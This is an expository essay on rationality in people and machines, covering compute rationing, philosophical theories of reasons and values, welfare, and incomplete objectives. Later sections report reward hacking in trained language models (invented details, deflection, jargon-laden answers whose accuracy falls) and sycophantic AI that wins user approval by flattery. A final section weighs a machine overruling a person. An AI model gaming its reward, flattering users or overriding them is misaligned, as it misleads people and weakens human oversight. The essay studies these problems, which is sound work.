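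Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate program to decide how much computation each question gets. The language model answers a question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and the most common answer wins. For each question, the best number of attempts $b$ is the one that maximises

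$$\text{accuracy}(b) - \lambda \times \text{cost}(b)$$

where $\lambda$ is a price chosen so that the total stays within the budget.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and we deduct 0.03 points for each attempt. Going from one attempt to four raises accuracy from 95% to 96% on an easy question, from 50% to 70% on a medium one, and not at all on a very hard one. The three extra attempts lose 0.09 points, so only the medium question should get them, and giving the most computation to the hardest question would waste it.

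With DeepSeek-V3 and an average budget of two attempts per question, the trained program solved 56.2% of a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 51.7% when every question got two attempts, 52.5% with a rule of thumb, and 57.1% with the best possible allocation, which requires knowing in advance how much extra attempts would help on each question.

Two attempts for every question is a weak baseline because a second vote can only agree with the first or tie with it, so it adds nothing. DeepSeek-V3 did just as well with one attempt as with two. The rule of thumb is a fairer baseline, and the program scored 3.7 points higher than the rule of thumb while using slightly less computation.

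These results show that rationing can improve a machine's performance without making the underlying model more capable. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the combined system learned to ration but the language model did not, so whether the machine learned to ration depends again on what we count as the machine. Their program sets only how many attempts a question gets, so the study doesn't test whether a model can abandon a question halfway through. Fan and colleagues mention another 2026 project, ROI-Reasoning, that trained models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, although the models had to take the questions in a fixed order.

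### What an equal test would require

None of these studies compared people and models on the same task with the same budget. Lieder and Russek and their colleagues studied people, while the others studied only models. We therefore can't tell from these results whether people or models spend their thinking better.

The chess players can't fairly be compared with the models in the exam. The players responded to the benefit of thinking, while the models hardly responded to the value of the questions. But a chess player has to make her moves in order, so she could not make the models' main mistake of taking the questions in order. She could also see her clock. People taking Fan and colleagues' exam might also start with the first question and run out of time.

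A fair test would give people and language models matching budgets, but people's time is measured in minutes and models' computation in tokens, and the two have no common unit. One solution is to give each agent the same fraction of what it would use without a limit. Fan and colleagues did something close to this in a second group of exams, on computer code, by making the budget about as tight, relative to what a question usually requires, as in the mathematics exams. Zhang (2026) adds in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* that a test should state its deadline and the resources allowed, and should score only the answer available by the deadline.

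Suppose a student who would need 100 minutes to work through an exam gets 40, and a model that would need 50,000 tokens gets 20,000. The researchers measure how many minutes or tokens each question takes on its own, then calculate the highest score that each could reach within its limit. This is 50 points for the student and 90 for the model. If the student then scores 45 and the model 63, the model has the higher score, but the student has reached 90% of her possible score and the model only 70%.

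Neither the student nor the model could be expected to reach 100%, because neither can predict exactly how long each question will take. The student is also harder to test, because after solving each question separately she will remember the answers when she takes the whole exam, whereas a model can start afresh. Researchers would have to estimate her times from similar questions or from other students, and an error in those estimates could change which of the two seems to have used its thinking time better.

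## Whether rationality also covers values and reasons

So far we have judged agents by how well they pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Many philosophers think a rational agent also needs goals worth pursuing, or at least good reasons for what it does. If they are right, a machine could know more than a person, choose perfectly according to its utility function, and still be less rational.

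### Calling utility maximisers "ethical"

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that utility maximisation is too thin an account of rationality because it leaves no difference between acting rationally and acting ethically. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Utilitarian ethics tells people to maximise utility.
2. So when we use utility maximisation to judge whether someone acted well, we are making an ethical judgement.
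3. If acting rationally also means maximising utility, nobody can act rationally but unethically, or ethically but irrationally.
4. We want to keep that distinction, so rationality must be something else.

They propose calling agents that merely maximise utility "ethical" and keeping the word "rational" for something broader.

Suppose a burglar cares only about money. He expects to gain €500 from breaking into an empty house, after allowing for the risk of arrest, and the owners would lose €2,000. Breaking in is his best choice under a utility function that records his own preferences, but a bad choice under one that counts everyone's welfare equally. He would be acting rationally but unethically, which should be impossible according to the third step. That step works only if "utility" means the same thing in both definitions, but economists use it for an agent's preferences and utilitarians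 use it for what is morally good.

Besold and Uckelman accept that maximising utility has no moral quality in itself, but they think it acquires one when we use it as a standard for judging people. However, a chess coach who tells a player that she should have moved her rook is applying a standard without judging her morally.

For some machines, the rational choice is also the ethical one. If an ambulance service should aim to save the most lives, and its dispatch program maximises lives saved, then the program's best choice is also the ethical choice. This depends on the utility function the designers chose, because the program would maximise a burglar's utility function just as well.

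Besold and Uckelman anticipate the objection that many people reject utilitarianism, think ethics is about rules or character, and so can deny that a utility maximiser is ethical. They reply that it would then be unclear whether the maximiser is rational either, because otherwise it could act rationally but unethically. This weakens their case, because they began by complaining that the definition rules out acting rationally but unethically, and now they are inclined to rule it out themselves.

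Philosophers more often worry that defining rationality by the agent's own goals separates it too much from ethics. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, notes that if being rational just means taking the right means to your ends, it isn't always rational to be moral.

Besold and Uckelman have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the meaning of "utility". When we call people rational in everyday life, we mean more than that their preferences are consistent. Following the economist Tyler Cowen, they say we can also ask whether someone formed her values by a sensible process, and whether she has the right values. A man who has inherited a feud with his neighbours may pursue it consistently and efficiently, but we might still call him irrational because he has never asked what it is about.

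They also claim that AI researchers want machines to reason as people do, not as people ought to, because we find human-like behaviour familiar and easy to understand. A perfectly rational machine, they write, would almost certainly fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. If human reasoning were the standard, a machine could not become more rational than people by avoiding their mistakes. That standard may suit a machine built for conversation, but a program that calculates drug doses should not copy doctors' arithmetic errors. It only needs to explain its results in a way doctors can follow.

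### Whether a goal can be irrational

On the instrumental view, which philosophers associate with David Hume, reason can show us how to get what we want but not what to want. A woman who drinks from a bottle of bleach because she thinks it is water has made a factual mistake. If she knows it is bleach and wants to drink it anyway, an instrumentalist can criticise her only if drinking it conflicts with something else she wants, such as staying alive.

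The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a problem for the simplest version of this view. You have a reason to buy a ticket to Leeds only if you have a reason to go there. If reason only passed support from ends to means, there would be no support to pass on, and nobody would have a reason to do anything. One solution is to add that wanting something gives you a reason to bring it about, but this is already a claim about ends. Others reply that the reason comes from the value of what you want.

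Some philosophers look for irrationality in how a person's attitudes fit together. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. This kind of criticism covers more than the choice of means, but it doesn't determine which goals a person should have.

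Derek Parfit thought that some goals are irrational in themselves. In *Reasons and Persons*, which Bostrom (2012) quotes in *The Superintelligent Will*, he imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain like anyone else. He has no false beliefs. He knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it.

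This man's preferences can fail a consistency test. Suppose a clinic offers him a mild procedure on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday, and charges €10 for each change of appointment. On Monday he pays to move from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he pays to move back. He has lost €20 and is back to his original appointment. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street made the related point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. An instrumentalist can then blame that conflict without calling Monday's preference irrational.

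But the man could avoid losing money by booking an appointment that he can't change. He would still have arranged to suffer agony to avoid a mild pain. Parfit's explanation covers this case too: the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. Parfit thought it irrational to draw an arbitrary line, like a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but ignores those a quarter of a mile further away. He didn't object to every unusual desire. He loved cold showers, accepted that other people hate them, and thought neither attitude irrational.

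An instrumentalist might say that the man would lose his indifference if he knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit replied that this might be true by definition, if nobody with such a preference counts as thinking clearly, but then the instrumentalist has already accepted that some desires are irrational. Otherwise the claim is a prediction that may be false. The man already knows the relevant facts, so it is hard to see what more information would change.

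Other philosophers define rationality as responding correctly to reasons. On this view, the man is irrational because he ignores the strong reason the agony gives him to choose Wednesday. Many of these philosophers count only the reasons an agent is aware of, much as we judged Nadia's repair by the evidence she had.

### A powerful machine with a pointless goal

Bostrom used Parfit's example to explain his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The man in the example could have as much of this skill as anyone, so Bostrom didn't need to decide whether the man was irrational. Bostrom also gave his own example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

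Suppose a machine that is very good at planning has the goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, and it closes the beaches and digs up the hotels so that it doesn't miss any. An instrumentalist will call it rational if this is the best way to get an accurate count. Parfit could say that a count nobody needs isn't worth wanting. If rationality means responding to reasons, the machine fails because it ignores the islanders' reasons for it to stop. But the islanders lose their beaches whichever view is correct, unless the machine cares about being rational in one of these senses.

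The forecast would change if a machine intelligent enough to dig up an island would also discover that it shouldn't, and would stop for that reason. The forum discussion *Superintelligence 9* sets out this objection and notes that such machines would be less dangerous only if the moral truth happened to favour people. On Hume's view, the objection fails because beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Bostrom didn't want to rely on Hume, so he gave three other answers. The machine's desire to count sand might be strong enough to override any moral belief. It might be excellent at planning without ever forming moral beliefs. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

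These answers show that a brilliant sand-counter is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. As a small-scale analogy, a chess program that a programmer has changed to try to lose can still search just as far ahead as before. Bostrom also allowed some exceptions, such as that a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and that a machine whose urgent goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

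If the thesis is true, more computing power can make a machine better at reaching its goals without improving the goals. The sand-counter might then be more rational than any person on the instrumental view. On the other views, a forgetful islander who wants to protect her home may be more rational in her goals, though she is much worse at achieving them.

### Acting on commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that economists also have too narrow a view of why people act. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), his example was the economist Francis Edgeworth, who held that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen replied that a choice can be a compromise between several considerations, of which a person's own welfare may be only one.

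Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. After a flood, Tom gives €50 to the victims out of sympathy. The news upsets him, and giving makes him feel better, which raises his welfare from 6 to 8 on some scale. Ines isn't upset, and giving lowers her welfare from 8 to 7, but she gives out of commitment because she thinks she ought to. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy is less of a threat to the orthodox theory. This makes sense, since Tom still does what is best for himself.

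A defender of the theory can reply that a utility function may include anything a person values. If helping counts for 2 in Ines's utility function, giving is worth 7 + 2 = 9 and keeping the money is worth 8, so she maximises utility by giving. The function can even include strict rules. Someone who refuses to break a promise, even to stop two other people from breaking theirs, maximises a utility function in which only her own broken promises, rather than everyone's, lower her utility.

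This reply is correct, but it makes the theory much weaker. We gave helping a value of 2 only because Ines gave the money. If she had kept it, we would have given helping a value below 1. Sen objected to a similar move, which he called definitional egoism. If we define people's interests so that whatever they choose is in their interest, he argued, calling them self-interested means only that their choices are consistent. If we may also redescribe the outcomes to fit each choice, as we could with Clara's landscape, calling them self-interested doesn't even mean that their choices are consistent.

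This creates a problem for the claim that machines are more rational. If utility includes only an agent's own welfare, Ines counts as irrational, though her donation seems reasonable. If it can include anything, every person and machine maximises utility, and none is more rational than another. To get a useful standard, we have to say which values may count, and that requires a view about what makes a reason good.

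According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Sen later defined rationality as subjecting one's choices, objectives and values to reasoned scrutiny, and he thought that rational choice theory demanded too little. On this definition, a machine that only searches for better ways to count sand does only part of what rationality requires, because it never examines whether to count sand.

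Besold and Uckelman describe another definition, the economist Itzhak Gilboa's, under which behaviour is rational if the agent would not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. A shopper who learns that she chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and wishes she had chosen differently, was irrational. The sand-counter would probably count as rational, since no analysis would make it want to stop. Gilboa also thought that we can't call someone irrational on the basis of an analysis she can't understand. A machine that understands more than a person could therefore be irrational for making a mistake that would be excusable in the person.

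### Choosing weights for several goals

Most agents have more than one goal, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. In his 2019 paper, Marwala argued that this makes machine rationality subjective. A steel aircraft would be very strong but burn too much fuel, while one made of very light material might break apart in the air. A computer can find the best design only after someone has decided how much strength matters compared with fuel use.

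The table shows five imaginary designs, with strength and fuel economy each scored out of 100. The last three columns give each design's overall score when strength gets a weight of 20%, 50% or 80% and fuel economy gets the remaining weight.

| Design | Strength | Fuel economy | 20% strength | 50% strength | 80% strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 90 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Sturdy | 79 | 54 | 59 | 66.5 | 74 |
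| Middle | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Dated | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Light | 40 | 85 | 76 | 62.5 | 49 |

The Middle design is stronger than the Dated one and uses less fuel, so nobody who cares about both goals should choose the Dated one. Each of the other four is better than its rivals in at least one respect. Together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that you can't improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Marwala wrote that where a designer ends up on this frontier is "completely subjective".

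Marwala was right that optimisation doesn't supply the weights, but some designs are still better than others. The Dated design loses whatever the weights are, and once we have chosen the weights, the computer's answer is no longer a matter of opinion. Some choices of weights are also better than others. If the Light design would break up in an ordinary storm, a designer who picked it to save fuel would have made a serious mistake.

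An airline can also choose from the frontier without using weights. No choice of weights gives the Sturdy design the highest score, because the Middle design beats it when strength counts for less than 64% and the Heavy design beats it when strength counts for more than 56%. But an airline that required a strength of at least 75, and then wanted the best fuel economy, would choose the Sturdy design.

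Marwala also counted ties as a source of subjectivity. In Marwala's example, Thendo can fly from Johannesburg to Cairo with either of two airlines, and both flights have the same utility. Thendo chooses Lufthansa because it sounds better, but if that matters to him, the flights didn't have the same utility. A machine facing a tie would have to choose at random, and its choice would be no less rational because either flight has a regret of zero.

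### Values without a common measure

In the aircraft example, we assumed that some set of weights was right, or at least that someone could choose one. Some philosophers think that certain values can't be traded off at an exact rate. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes incommensurable things as those that "lack a common measure", though philosophers use the word for several different ideas.

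The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. The two don't seem equal either, because an extra €500 a year as a lawyer wouldn't seem to make law the better career. The reasoning is the same as with Thornley's egg and wedding album, but Raz's example concerns which option is better rather than which one someone prefers.

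Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some think either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald". A person can be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it.

Chang thinks two things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. She argues that such a small improvement could not make a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Critics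 have challenged this argument, which resembles a well-known puzzle about vagueness in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet losing enough of them does.

### Whether more information can settle the weights

More information can help when the goals are means to something else. Airlines want strong aircraft mainly because they are safer. If engineers discover that no storm puts enough stress on an aircraft to require a strength above 70, the Heavy and Sturdy designs waste fuel. But suppose the extra strength of the Heavy design would prevent one death every ten years and cost €40 million in fuel. The engineers then have to weigh lives against money instead of strength against fuel, and they can't settle that with more measurements of the aircraft.

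If the weights are supposed to reflect what passengers want, a machine can ask them or study what they pay for, though what people prefer isn't always good for them. Passengers may also disagree. If half give strength a weight of 80% and half give it 20%, the first group would choose the Heavy design and the second the Light one. Averaging their weights gives 50%, which selects the Middle design, nobody's first choice. Deciding whether to average, vote or draw lots also requires a value judgment.

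Computation can show how much the choice of weights matters. The Middle design scores highest whenever strength has a weight between about 33% and 60%. Two engineers who would give strength weights of 40% and 55% can therefore agree on a design without agreeing on the weight.

Whether more information would settle the comparison between Raz's two careers depends on why they are hard to compare. If one career is better and we don't know which, a machine with enough information might find out. If "better" is vague, more facts about the careers won't help, although we could agree on a more precise meaning. Parfit thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even "if we knew the full facts". If this is one of them, no amount of information or computation would produce an exact ranking.

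Suppose a program that scores careers gives law 81.2 points and music 80.9, and a student chooses music. If law really is slightly better, she has probably made a small mistake. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If law and music are on a par, the 0.3-point difference comes from the weights the program's designers happened to choose. On Rabinowicz's view, the student is then no less rational than the program, even if it used a thousand more facts about the careers than she did.

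## When more utility means less welfare

Sofia watches short videos for three hours every evening. The app that picks them has a utility function that counts the minutes she watches, so its utility rises as she stays up later. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, may meanwhile be rising or falling. To find out which, we need a view of what welfare is.

### Theories of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the app benefits Sofia if she enjoys the videos more than whatever else she would have done, which we can't tell from the minutes alone.

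The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. It would give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, and you wouldn't know you were attached to it. Many people say they would refuse, because they want to write a novel and not just to experience writing one. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from life if they value achievements for their own sake, which would explain the refusal even if only pleasure matters.

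Desire theories hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Economists moved towards this view because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices are easy to observe. If Sofia's choices show what she wants, each video she picks makes her better off, and the app's score is a fair measure of her welfare. But Parfit imagined a free, highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure and causes suffering if you miss a dose. Taking it up would give you a strong desire every morning that you could always satisfy, but hardly anyone thinks this would improve your life. A desire theorist can answer by giving priority to desires about your life as a whole, such as Sofia's wish to finish her degree.

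Some desire theorists count only the desires you would have if you knew the facts. Their standard case is a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood. He could leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what that would be like, so he stays. He gets what he wants, but he might have had a better life as a gardener. By this standard, a video counts in the app's favour only if Sofia would still have chosen it knowing how tired she would be the next day.

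According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If so, the app could be making Sofia's life worse even if she loves the videos and knows exactly what she loses by watching them. Critics call such theories elitist. One compromise is that friendship and knowledge benefit a person only if she also wants or enjoys them.

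### Why preferences and welfare diverge

Serving people's preferences can make them worse off, unless welfare simply is the satisfaction of whatever they currently want. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes someone who drinks a beverage containing arsenic because she thinks it is safe, a smoker who knows he would be better off quitting but lacks the willpower, and a slightly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger. Like Ines when she gave money after the flood, the person who gives away her sandwich does what she prefers and ends up slightly worse off.

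Preferences also adapt to what is available, a point that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits to Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Suppose a woman wants five things, including schooling and a job, but her family allows her only two of the other three, so she has 40% of what she wants. After twenty years she no longer wants the three she can't have, so she has 100% of what she wants, although her situation is the same. A program that maximised this percentage could do so by persuading people to want less.

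Defenders of preferences reply that only informed preferences about the person's own life should count. This deals with the arsenic and sandwich cases. It works less well for adapted preferences, because the woman may know what schools are like. We could exclude preferences that people form under bad conditions, but then we need to say which conditions are bad for people, and economists turned to preferences partly to avoid that question.

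Even someone who cares only about her own pleasure can choose badly. Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight a person gives to an outcome when she chooses, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels while it lasts. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds during which the water warmed by about a degree. When people had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. If the pain rates 8 for each of the first 60 seconds and 6 for each of the next 30, the total is 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. People seem to have chosen by how the trials ended. A machine that learned from these choices would give them more pain. It is doubtful that a slightly better memory was worth half a minute of pain, although people do have to live with their memories.

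### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can use preferences without claiming that welfare consists of satisfying them. On his view, a person's choices are evidence of what is good for her when she has true beliefs about her options, judges her own welfare competently, and is trying to promote it. He relies on platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, to tell when these conditions hold.

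Hersch objects that the platitudes support other measures equally well. Suppose a town's residents would pay more for a car park than for a footpath, but surveys find that people with a footpath nearby are more satisfied with their lives. Hausman's account lets the town council use either kind of evidence but gives no guidance on which to follow. Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the strategy doesn't yet fully solve the problem of connecting preferences with welfare.

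A defender could answer that evidence can be useful without being the best available. The residents may know things that no survey covers, such as how many of them have trouble walking. This seems right, so a machine should treat choices as more or less reliable depending on how people made them. For example, it should treat what Sofia picks at one in the morning as weak evidence about what is good for her.

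### A measure that leaves something out

Scores can also mislead because they omit things that matter. Suppose Sofia's welfare depends on entertainment, $a$, and sleep, $b$, according to

$$W = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

and she has 10 units of time to divide between them. The app's measure counts only $a$.

| Entertainment | Sleep | Measured score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
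| 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Between the second row and the last, the score doubles and welfare falls by 29%. But both rise from 1 to 5 units of entertainment, so a designer who tested a weak version of the app that could only get Sofia to watch for 5 units would conclude that the measure worked. A more capable version with the same measure makes her worse off than she was at the start.

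Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out general conditions under which this happens. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility $U$ increases with each of them. Resources are limited, which they express as a constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ on the state of the world $s$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute. A machine maximises a fixed measure that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

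Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and spend the freed resources on an attribute it counts. This is why sleep ends at zero in the table.

That may be bad without being disastrous. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility $u$, the set

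$$\{ s : C(s) \leq 0 \text{ and } U(s) \geq u \}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. When this holds, then for any $u$, however low, maximising any such incomplete measure eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When it doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for at least some incomplete measures.

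Sofia can't sleep less than zero hours, so her welfare stops falling at 3.16. Suppose instead that $b$ is her bank balance, which can be negative, and that her welfare is $\sqrt{a} + b$. Raising $a$ to 100 would take $b$ to −90 and her welfare to −80, and her welfare would keep falling as $a$ rose further.

The theorem applies only to a machine that can trade the omitted attributes for the ones it counts and that never stops optimising. Not every flawed measure does harm. The route planner that overestimated every journey by ten minutes still picked the fastest route. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), whether a flawed measure does harm depends on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

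### Updating the measure

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes as they are. If Sofia has 1 unit of entertainment, 5 of sleep and 4 of spare time, and the app may turn only the spare time into entertainment, it can raise her welfare from 3.24 to 4.47, and every increase in its score also increases her welfare. They admit that it is hard to get a machine to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

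The other remedy is to keep changing the measure so that it counts whatever matters most at the moment. In the table's first row, another unit of entertainment adds welfare at a rate of 0.5 per unit and sleep at 0.17, so the app should count entertainment. At 5 units each, the two rates are equal and Sofia should stop the app. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision improves welfare if the machine wastes no resources and makes only small changes between reviews. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. They also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each review, the person has the machine trade the attribute that matters most against the one that matters least, while holding everything else fixed.

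All this assumes that people can tell how much each attribute matters, and that the machine lets them change its measure.

### Experiments on over-optimised scores

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that has learned from people's judgments to score answers. The reward model is the incomplete measure here. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained models this way and checked the results with two other reward models that stood in for true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality, which levelled off but didn't collapse. Depending on the reward model used in training, the language models learned to invent details about things that don't exist or to deflect factual questions.

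*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a worse outcome in a model trained on legal reasoning. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45, its score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, on a separate set of 320 questions, it missed 141 that it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously missed. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

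These experiments measure the quality of answers, not anyone's welfare. Studies of users come closer to measuring welfare. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to an AI model about a conflict. Those who talked to a version that flattered them rated its responses 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more willing to use it again. They were also 1.06 points more convinced that they were right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the conflict. Some of them may have been right, so we can't say that each was worse off, but the flattery raised their ratings without giving them any information about who was right.

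*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations and found that those with the potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training a model on these ratings might therefore encourage such conversations. The ratings record only what users thought at the time, and some may have changed their minds later.

There is some evidence that supervision helps. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the researchers penalised models when an audit found a fault, and compared frequent small penalties with rare large ones. For example, a 20% chance of losing 10 points and a 2% chance of losing 100 both give an average loss of 2 points. Raising the chance of an audit from 2% to 20% while keeping the average loss the same improved the models' win rate, as judged by another model, by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large penalties were barely better than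 no audits. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Both results fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to review machines often, though neither shows that reviewing is enough.

### Machines that don't know what people want

Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from what people do. In an interview for *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory* (Burrows, 2015), the computer scientist David Parkes described a program that shows a buyer pairs of houses and asks which she prefers until it has enough information to choose one for her.

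A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to ask. Suppose a program can buy a house for Hugo. It assigns a 70% chance that he would like the house, a result worth 10 to him, and a 30% chance that he would hate it, a result worth −20. Buying without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If Hugo knows whether he would like the house, asking first raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the program buys only if he would like it. If the program were certain that he would like the house, it would expect no benefit from asking.

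As with Nadia's gauge, asking is useful only if the answers are reliable enough. If Hugo is right 80% of the time, whether or not the house suits him, asking is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. If he is right only half the time, it is worth 0.5, which is less than buying without asking. The proposal also aims to satisfy preferences rather than improve welfare. Parkes himself warned that the preferences a machine infers from your choices may not be the ones you should have.

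A machine that learns from choices also has to allow for mistakes. A common method assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of choosing option $c$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose Hugo chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. This fits a person with $\beta = 1$ for whom tea is worth 1 more than coffee. It fits equally well a person with $\beta = -1$ for whom coffee is worth 1 more, and who tends to choose what he likes less. The second explanation is absurd, but no number of such choices can rule it out.

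Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, as in resource-rational analysis, and giving more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. If Hugo spends an hour finding the cheapest flight and then accepts expensive insurance with a quick click, the machine should infer that he cares about money and probably overlooked the insurance. This seems a clear improvement for mistakes like his, but it doesn't help with the woman who no longer wants an education, since she may have thought about it for years.

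### Agreed norms in place of preferences

More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should follow standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than maximise preferences. In their view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those values but a poor target. Under such standards, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what you want, leaves hard choices to you, and refuses to harm others on your behalf.

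One example is a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, so developers who simply added up the answers would build it. An agreement that included the writers of those stories might give the writers a veto.

The main attraction of such rules is that people can agree on them without agreeing on what makes a life go well. Hedonists and objective-list theorists could both accept that a video app must let viewers set a time limit and must then keep to it. People may still disagree about the rules, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rules are easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes, and that machines could follow the rules people would agree to if they negotiated. However, someone has to predict what people would agree to, and a developer may bias the prediction in its company's favor.

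Norms don't remove the problem of incomplete measures either. Developers still have to train machines to follow them, usually with scores, and scores can mislead, as when the legal model learned to sound like a lawyer while getting more answers wrong. Norms also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current methods for optimising a fixed snapshot of preferences while users and the world keep changing. A fixed list of rules would have the same fault. Negotiated norms therefore look most useful as regularly revised limits on what a machine may do in pursuit of a score.

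### Whether a machine may overrule a person

Suppose a health program correctly predicts that Sofia would be better off if she went to bed at eleven. Should it be able to turn off her videos when she wants to keep watching?

The case for overruling people is strongest when they hold false beliefs. If someone is about to drink arsenic by mistake, a robot that knocks the glass out of her hand is helping her get what she wants, which is to stay alive. And if machines judge people's interests better than people do, deferring to people leads to worse choices. If Sofia makes the better choice in 70 out of 100 decisions about her health and a program would make it in 90, letting her decide means 20 fewer good choices.

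But the program could explain its reasons. If that raised her to 88, overruling her would gain only 2 more, and she would lose control of all 100. Some objective-list theorists count running your own life as part of welfare, so that loss could easily outweigh the gain. A desire theorist would object instead that if the monk doesn't want to be a gardener, making him one satisfies no desire he has, even if he would want it once he knew more.

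A theory of welfare also doesn't settle when we may interfere in people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can have very elitist views about what is good for people and still oppose all such interference.

A machine may also misread what a person is trying to do. Hersch describes someone who knowingly drinks the arsenic because nothing else will convince the authorities that it is in a water supply used by millions of people. However much a robot knew about arsenic, it would stop her if it didn't know her plan, and those millions would drink the contaminated water.

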